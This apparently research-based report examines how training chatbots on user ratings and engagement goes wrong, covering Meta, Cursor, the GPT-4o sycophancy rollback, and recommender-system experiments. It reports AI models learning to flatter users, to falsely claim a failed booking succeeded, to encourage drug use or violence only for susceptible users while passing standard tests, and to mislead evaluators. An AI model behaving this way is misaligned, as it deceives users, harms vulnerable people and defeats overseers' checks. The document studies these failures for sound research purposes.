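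Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a weak argument for training on hearts, because the aggressive version raised the rate of hearts by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

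The reward model worked better for forecasting. Across ten earlier chatbot models, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. A developer can use such a score to reject some bad candidates without waiting for users. However, Meta had not trained those ten models to earn hearts, and a score may stop predicting well once models are trained to raise it. Han and colleagues also caution that slow outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict.

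### Who leaves feedback

Users rate a small and unusual share of conversations. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations with the chatbot, requests for recommendations, and personal writing. The aggressive version's largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. A reward based on hearts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles a tax question, and Meta's reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

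Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. In 10,000 conversations, 80 satisfied and 80 dissatisfied users leave one, so approval appears to be 50%. If both groups keep rating at the same rates, developers can still use the ratings to tell which of two models people like better. But if a new model ends its answers so warmly that 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, apparent approval rises to 67% even though no more users are satisfied. Training on ratings can therefore reward a model for changing which users leave them.

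Users also sometimes penalise a model for behaving correctly. They rarely add a heart when it refuses a dangerous request, so Meta's reward model gave some justified refusals low scores. Filtering these cases out of the training data helped only slightly, and Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counter the effect.

Praise can also be misleading, because some users give it to encourage harmful answers. Liu and colleagues studied conversations from WildChat, a free chatbot service, and LMSYS, a site where people compare models. Praise was rare in both, and the requests that preceded it were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. On LMSYS, many of these requests came from users trying to get a model past its safety rules, who praised it to draw out more harmful answers. Complaints were more common than praise, especially later in a conversation. Few complaints were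 about refusals, which made up less than 3% of the answers in every group they examined.

Implicit feedback avoids part of this bias because nobody has to decide to leave a rating. But it still gives the most weight to the people who use the product most, unless the developer corrects for this. A programmer who makes 200 requests a day contributes 100 times as much data as one who makes two. Cursor thinks the dependence on particular users could be useful, and is exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations whose code differs from the norm.

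### Harm directed at a few users

Rewarding a model based on user ratings can also teach it to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before the Meta and Cursor experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from other language models playing the users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

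In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. Users tended to give the model low ratings if it mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in these conversations gave good ratings for such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions of themselves, and gave them harmful advice while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned it more reward from the 2% without losing reward from the other 98%, as harmful advice to everyone would have done. In the main setup, the descriptions suggested that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

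An A/B test could easily miss such behaviour. If harm affects only 2% of users, the average effect is a fiftieth of the effect on those users. Because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it, the test would need about 2,500 times as many people. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the behaviour. The model's scores after training with 2% susceptible users were the same as before.

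The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. The model's scores on safety tests improved, but it remained harmful in the conversations about personal problems. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of the trip instead.

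These results depend on the simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to reward harmful answers in certain situations. The experiments show what training can do if some real users reward harmful answers in this way and the model can identify them. They do not measure how many such users there are or how strongly their ratings would affect a commercial model. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

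Later evidence comes from commercial products. Training for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta's later results confirmed that a chatbot can learn tricks from real users' reactions, though the tricks were mostly harmless. Neither case shows a model singling out vulnerable people. Meta's analysis by type of conversation could miss this, because vulnerable users can have the same kinds of conversation as other users.

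### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks. Longer tasks would also lengthen the training loop. Suppose waiting for the user takes one hour of the present five-hour cycle. If tasks grow to eight hours and everything else stays the same, a cycle would take 12 hours, and Cursor could release two versions a day instead of almost five. A programmer who now gives eight judgments in a working day would give only one, so Cursor would need eight times as many programmers to fill the same batch in the same time. People who run several agents at once would make up part of the difference.

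A verdict on a long task also gives little information about which step went wrong. According to Cursor, a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one failed tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May 2026, the company therefore added feedback at individual steps. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model more likely to choose a valid tool, and training then makes it more likely to make the same choice without the hint. The developer can use this method to correct mistakes it can already describe, without waiting for user feedback, but the method doesn't measure whether the finished work was what the user wanted.

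Tasks are already getting longer. In January 2026, Cursor reported experiments with coding agents that ran on their own for weeks. Cursor's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!* presents a model from August that focuses particularly on long-running work. If Cursor kept releasing a version every five hours, it would release more than 30 during a week-long task. The user's feedback would then apply to a model that Cursor had long since replaced or, if the agent switched to each new version, to the combined work of all of them.

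## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered, validated or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The updated model praised bad ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, on 29 April and 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to both accounts, users in the A/B test had liked the update.

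### Changes that looked good separately

An update to GPT-4o usually combines many small changes to training, which OpenAI tests separately and then merges into one model. In its second post, OpenAI says the April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

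An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores an honest answer 0.10 points higher than a flattering one, and three changes reduce that lead by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by at least 0.05, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, so training starts to reinforce flattery. Someone testing the changes one at a time would see the lead shrink but not reverse.

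One of the April changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from the teams that examined the update, who found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

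It is unclear how new this use of ratings was. In its first post, OpenAI described ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in its second, it said that this update introduced the additional reward. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI apparently hadn't used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

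### What OpenAI knew before the launch

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and OpenAI compared these in an A/B test. The best performer was known internally as HH. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

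OpenAI's posts don't mention HH or return visits. They say only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and that such tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Neither account gives the length of the test, the number of users or the size of the effect.

The offline evaluations also looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions specifically tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

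The only warning came from staff who talk to each model before launch, and OpenAI's account differs from the newspaper's on how clear it was. OpenAI says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The newspaper's sources describe a more specific objection. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

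Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem in chat but did not record it in the formal results. The difference affects how we judge the decision, because a vague impression is easier to dismiss than a named problem that the company's own rules discourage. OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from test users, and that this was the wrong decision.

### From rollout to rollback

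The dates in the table come from OpenAI's second post.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the effect |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

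Users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) includes a 26 April report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. By then OpenAI had finished the rollout, which reached everyone within two days. It did most of its monitoring afterwards, so it had little chance to stop partway. On 29 April, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paying ones.

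The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. It returned ChatGPT to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. They also report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on its next main model, says such adjustments are easy to make but have less effect than changes to post-training. OpenAI withdrew the April update in about a day, and released GPT-5, which it had specifically trained to be less sycophantic, more than three months later, on 7 August.

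### Which check failed

The A/B test seems to have measured users' preferences correctly, but it failed to detect the harm because none of its metrics showed sycophancy in enough detail. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings its A/B tests use to judge a model, so better ratings could just mean that this part of the training had worked. The reported rise in return visits was more independent evidence that users liked the update, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

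Average results can also hide strong objections from a few people. On the OpenAI podcast (OpenAI, 2025), the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that only a small fraction of its most active users had flagged the problem and that many ordinary users hadn't noticed it. If he is right, a larger test of the same metrics would have given a more precise but equally favourable result.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. The testers were right, but it is harder to say how much weight their impression deserved at the time, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers have doubts about updates that turn out well. If that happens half the time, a doubt is weak evidence, but if it almost never happens, a doubt is a good reason to delay the launch. A company could measure this by recording its testers' predictions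 before each launch and comparing them with the results.

A sycophancy evaluation would have given OpenAI a measurement to weigh against its favourable results. OpenAI could even have used answers from the same A/B test. Before releasing GPT-5, it checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This required checking the answers for flattery, but not waiting longer for users' reactions.

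### Would a longer test have caught it?

OpenAI's first post suggests that it might have. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Flattery may well lose its appeal over time, as warmth did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but that would have changed the decision only if HH had fallen behind the old model on the metrics OpenAI was using.

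The history of GG suggests that more time alone would not have been enough. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GG came out on 27 March, 29 days before the company completed the rollout of HH. In that time it reached far more people, for longer, than a typical A/B test would. OpenAI did not withdraw it, and later made it the default again. GG was probably less sycophantic than HH, so this is only indirect evidence about what a longer test of HH would have shown.

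The number of people who saw the update probably mattered more than how long they used it. Suppose one user in 100,000 notices the flattery and complains in public. That would be 5,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time, but only 50 in an A/B test on 1% of users, and those 50 may not know that their version differs from everyone else's. Extending the test from one week to four would not produce four times as many complainants, because the users stay the same. A slower rollout might have helped more. At the same assumed rate, releasing the update to 5% of users first would have produced about 250 public complaints while the other 95% kept the old model.

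A longer study also has to persuade decision-makers. OpenAI helped run the study by Fang and colleagues, and the results came out in March 2025. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes, and safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break from very long sessions. According to three employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI adopted the nudges only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

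### What OpenAI promised, and what it has documented

The best-documented remedy is the sycophancy evaluation. The GPT-5 system card reports scores on a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery (lower is better). The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI doesn't give a score for the withdrawn April update, so these results don't show whether the evaluation would have prevented its release.

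OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This creates a new version of the old problem, since a model can learn to flatter in ways the scoring system misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but warns that subtler flattery would be more dangerous because users wouldn't notice it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scoring system in training and the later tests. If it did, the tests could miss the same kinds of flattery.

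OpenAI took longer to build evaluations for related problems. It already had research on emotional reliance in May, but launched GPT-5 in August without a benchmark for it. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version of ChatGPT's default model followed the company's rules in 51% of its answers on the emotional-reliance test and 27% on the mental-health test. The October update scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the error rate in ordinary use was lower than these figures suggest. But the results show that a model could pass the new sycophancy checks and still have serious behavioural problems that nobody had tested for.

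OpenAI also piloted a check for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it released in March 2026. In this check, the new model rewrites the last answer in recent real conversations.

OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looks good. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. The release notes up to May 2026 mention no launch that OpenAI stopped for such a reason, but they mainly list models that it did release. In the closest case, in June 2025, automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags after an update to another model, o4-mini, and OpenAI withdrew the update less than a week after deploying it. This is evidence that OpenAI detected a problem quickly after release, but not that it had become stricter about what it releases.

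OpenAI had planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model before launch, but only for some cases. The release notes for the same period don't mention such a phase, though OpenAI may have used one anyway.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to explain small updates better. In August 2024, it admitted in its notes that it couldn't say exactly how a new version's answers differed. In its note of 25 April 2025, it called the changes to GPT-4o's responses subtle and did not mention the new reward. Later entries are more specific. One from March 2026, for example, describes an update that reduces teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", but the entry doesn't list known limitations, which OpenAI had promised to include even for incremental updates.

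### When users lost GPT-4o

Users surprised OpenAI again in August 2025. When it launched GPT-5, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everyone except subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had depended on the model for their work, and others felt they had lost a companion. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Roth (2025) reported in *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it* that OpenAI announced the model's return a day after replacing it. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake.

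Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the decision in an interview with Heath, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. OpenAI had wanted to simplify the product because users kept saying they didn't want to choose between models. Turley was surprised by how attached people were to one particular model. Usage and growth still looked good a few days after the launch, but he cautioned that it was early and that the data might not adequately show how the most active users felt. As in April, a vocal minority had revealed a problem that did not appear in aggregate usage. OpenAI had A/B tested GPT-5's fast model before the launch, but testing a new model doesn't necessarily show how people will react to losing the old one for good.

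The complaints also conflicted. Users objected to GPT-4o's flattery in April, but in August they missed its warmth. Public complaints can alert a company to a problem within hours, but they don't show how many people share it or what most users would prefer. OpenAI responded partly by letting users choose among several personalities and, later, adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make the model warmer. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In a post on GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who missed the model directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

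OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. This figure probably understates demand, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had brought it back for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't have chosen it if the 0.1% refers to all users. Days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own replacements. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April. Software developers kept access through the company's programming interface.

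## Engagement and wellbeing in recommender systems and chatbots

Users in OpenAI's April 2025 test liked the flattering model and reportedly came back to it more often, but that didn't mean it was good for them. Social networks and search engines had the same problem years before chatbots did. Their *recommender systems*, the software that chooses which posts, videos or ads each person sees, rely heavily on *engagement*, meaning clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. These companies have also had time to run experiments lasting a year or more, and in some of them the long-term effect was the opposite of the effect in the first few weeks, or much larger.

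### Why longer use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, although the guest would rather the host took it away. Refilling a bowl of salad might have been right, but a host who only watches how much people eat can't tell the two cases apart.

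Their mathematical model describes someone scrolling through a feed who has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stop. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, an item is worth v on average, and after that it is worth nothing. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. The average number of items per visit, T, and the average net benefit, S, are then

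T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the person wanted and the second covers the items they scrolled through after they'd had enough. The extra items make the visit longer but reduce its benefit. The platform can measure T but not S. The values in the table are invented, with W = 1 and v = 1.5, and p is rounded.

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit (T) | Net benefit (S) |
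|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the thoughtful self's interest longer | 0 | 0.92 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Harder to resist | 0.71 | 0.90 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Harder still to resist | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |

In an A/B test that measured only visit length, the second and third feeds would look equally good, although one raises the benefit and the other halves it. If the last feed were any harder to resist, the person would expect opening the app to leave them worse off and would stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the feed with the longest visits gives the user no net benefit.

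Content that is hard to resist can also be more enjoyable. If v rises steadily by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1, the benefit in this example grows from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Visits get longer throughout, from 10 items at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5 and almost 19 at p = 0.9. Engagement therefore rises with benefit only up to p = 0.5, and the platform can't tell from the length of visits when p has passed that point.

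The model assumes the platform wants its users to benefit, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. It also suggests that return visits are more informative than long ones, because the thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. But a return only means that the person expects some benefit. Users of the second and third feeds would both come back, even though one group gets two and a half times as much from each visit. The model also assumes people can predict how much they will benefit, and it leaves out addiction, in which past use changes the value of later use.

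### Experiments in which time changed the answer

Advertising offers good examples because the immediate gain is obvious. A search engine that shows more ads can earn more money this week, but its users may gradually learn to ignore them, an effect Google calls *ads blindness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how the company measured this in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Running an A/B test for longer wasn't enough, because the immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and these variations can be larger than the change in users' habits.

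Google therefore added a *post-period* to its tests. For about three months, one group saw the new selection of ads and the other saw the old one. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from their earlier experience. This method gave no results until the end. To follow the change as it happened, Google also showed the new selection to a fresh random group each day, for that day only, and compared them with people who had seen it for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of ads, so only their past experience differed.

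*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that, across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. The direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, including the pages the ads led to, and good ads made people more willing to click. Google later cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The experiments measured clicking habits, which are at best indirect evidence that users were better off.

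The music service Pandora ran a longer test and published more of its figures. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which covered almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora kept nine groups, each with 1% of its listeners, on different amounts of advertising for 21 months, while another 10% of listeners continued with the usual amount. The average ranged from 2.7 ads per hour in the lightest group to 5.0 in the heaviest.

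In the first month or so, 1% more advertising reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the reduction was 0.07%, so a one-month experiment would have detected less than a third of it. The effect grew for a year and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the comparison group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more.

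About 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest was split roughly equally between people using it on fewer days and people not using it at all that month. A company that measured only how long people stayed after opening the app would have missed most of the loss.

*Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists on a Facebook test in which some users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. At first, these users visited less often. The data scientists suspected that happier users would eventually use Facebook more, so they let the test run for a year. Visits slowly recovered, and by the end the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more than the others. The data scientists give no effect sizes, so it's unclear how much Facebook gained or how many months it had to wait to see that the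 early result was wrong.

A company can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram began selecting the notifications that made the most difference to what people did, instead of those people were most likely to click on. Someone may click on a notification even though they would have opened Instagram without it. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

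### What people click on and what they say they want

Another way to check engagement is to ask people about the content it selects. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

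Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter had ranked highly, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, the preference was reversed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people wanted to see on average, but a poor one for political tweets.

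Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so a real platform might do better. The survey also captured only a single moment. Milli and colleagues cite a study that followed Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months and found that the ranking had no significant effect on their hostility towards political opponents.

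Replacing one engagement metric with another does not necessarily help. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would encourage "meaningful social interactions" by favouring posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. But the company still had to identify meaningful interactions from behaviour such as comments and shares, which angry posts also attract. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties using outrage to attract comments and shares.

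Experiments can also compare using a platform with not using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,844 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, then randomly assigned some of them to do it. Those who left were happier, watched more television alone, spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Newport, in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook*, cites a gain of 60 minutes a day and an improvement in wellbeing of around 25–40% of the effect usually attributed to therapy.

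Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that after the four weeks without Facebook, people used it less than before and wanted 14% less money to give it up. This suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. But they still wanted most of the original amount, so they also valued something about Facebook that the wellbeing questions may not have captured, such as the news. The experiment measures the effect of Facebook as a whole and doesn't show whether its ranking, notifications or any other feature made people less happy.

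Another Facebook experiment found that ads changed how much people used the site but had no detectable effect on how much they valued it. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a small random group of users on a version with almost no ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside this group, in 13 countries. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and made some of the offers real. The median user wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook without ads and $31.04 to give it up with them, a difference well within the margin of error. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site.

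Several of the researchers work for Meta, and the survey reached only people who still used Facebook. If ads had driven some users away, as they did at Pandora, those who minded them most would be missing from the comparison. Even so, the result suggests that time spent can change without a change in welfare. For example, an ad can shorten a visit to Facebook by taking people to another website, without making the visit less useful to them.

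### Trials of chatbots

Asking chatbot users what they prefer can also fail. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people received advice about interpersonal conflicts from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's advice made people less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

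The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. This may explain the effect, although the researchers explored the idea only after the main analysis. They also argue that anyone can be susceptible, not only people who are vulnerable or naive about technology. If so, an A/B test would detect this harm more easily than harm to a small group of users, provided it measured the right thing. Ratings, trust and users' intention to return would all have favoured the worse advice.

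This problem differs from the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the thoughtful self knows what is good for the person but fails to act on it. People who have scrolled for too long often know it and can say so in a survey, but people who have received flattering advice may sincerely believe it was good because they haven't heard the other side of the argument. They might change their minds once they see how the conflict turns out, but the developer's test may be over by then. The experiments measured people's intentions, so they don't show how many conflicts went unrepaired.

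In the four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues tested for effects on wellbeing directly. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. In the week-by-week analysis, neither the voice nor the kind of conversation had a statistically significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use.

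These relationships were weak. People whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness, about as much as participants' average loneliness fell in one or two weeks. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Although the analysis accounts for their earlier loneliness, a person who has a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more. The trial gives developers a reason to watch heavy users, but it doesn't show that reducing their use would make them feel better.

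Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's warmth, so their finding that attachment grew while the appeal of warmth faded is firmer evidence of cause. Their four-week trial was long for a chatbot study, but at Pandora most of the eventual effect appeared only after four weeks.

### What carries over from feeds to assistants

Chatbot developers use many of the same metrics as feed developers, including next-day return and daily active users, and can make the same mistakes with them. A feature that reminds people to talk to a chatbot will probably increase visits in its first week, as notifications did at Facebook. Users may learn over months which kinds of answer they can trust, much as Google's users learned whether the ads were worth clicking. A model that often gives convincing but wrong answers could therefore do well in a two-week test and lose users later.

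For many tasks, though, an assistant provides evidence of success that a feed doesn't. A programmer can see whether the code runs, and a customer knows whether the refund arrived. This evidence is weaker when the task has no clear end. A conversation about a marriage has no such check, and part of the harm from bad advice falls on someone who doesn't use the product and leaves no rating.

Subscriptions also change the incentives. Someone who pays a fixed monthly fee brings in no more money by talking for longer, and costs more to serve, while an ad-funded service earns more when people stay longer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a subscriber stays only if the expected benefit exceeds the price, which is a stricter condition than for opening a free app. Meeting that minimum is still little evidence of which of two satisfactory models is better for the user. New subscriptions can even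 be a sign that the free service has become worse, since Pandora sold more of them to the listeners who heard the most ads. A company that charges for subscriptions may also still want frequent use, as OpenAI's internal goal for daily users suggests.

The biggest difference is that a chatbot writes its content for one person, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing among countless posts to a host who could engineer chips so that guests eat as many as possible. The comparison fits a chatbot even better, because it can agree with a user's particular opinion in the user's own terms and change its approach if the user objects. Private conversations are also harder for outsiders to study. Milli and colleagues could collect public tweets and ask people about them, but a comparable study of chatbots would need users to share conversations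 that may contain their health problems or family arguments.

### Remedies and the time they take

The quickest remedy is a survey, which adds little time if it asks about something the person has just seen. Few people answer surveys, so platforms usually train a model to predict how everyone would answer. Facebook could use such a model to select notifications, sending those that users were predicted to rate five out of five. For chatbot advice, an immediate survey would have favoured the sycophantic answers. Asking a week later whether the advice had helped might work better, but it would add a week to each test, and the people who answered might not be typical.

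A *holdout group* is a small random group of users who don't receive a change, or a series of changes, for a long time. Facebook's ad-free group contained 0.5% of its users in 2022. The same share of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in early 2025 would have been 2.5 million people, enough to detect a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points in a return rate of 20%. A holdout doesn't have to delay a release, because everyone else gets the new version immediately. The company can also keep measuring effects for as long as it maintains the holdout, but measuring the effects of a year of use still takes a year.

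Holdouts are harder to run for a language model than for advertising. The company would have to keep serving an old model, with its old mistakes, to people who might have heard that everyone else has a better one. If it released five major updates during the year, the comparison would show their combined effect but not which of them was responsible. A separate holdout for each update would solve that problem but would require running several old models at once. It may be more practical to withhold only one feature, such as memory or reminders, from a small group and give that group every other improvement.

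Google's post-period could also work for chatbots. A developer might give two groups a warmer and a cooler model for a month, then switch everyone to the same one. If the first group kept returning more often, or found it harder to stop, the difference would reflect a habit formed during that month. Each such test took Google about three months and provided only one example for building a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. Hohnhold and colleagues note that having so little data is unusual at Google. They also found changes to the appearance of the page much harder to predict than changes to the ads, and a new chatbot personality may be harder still.

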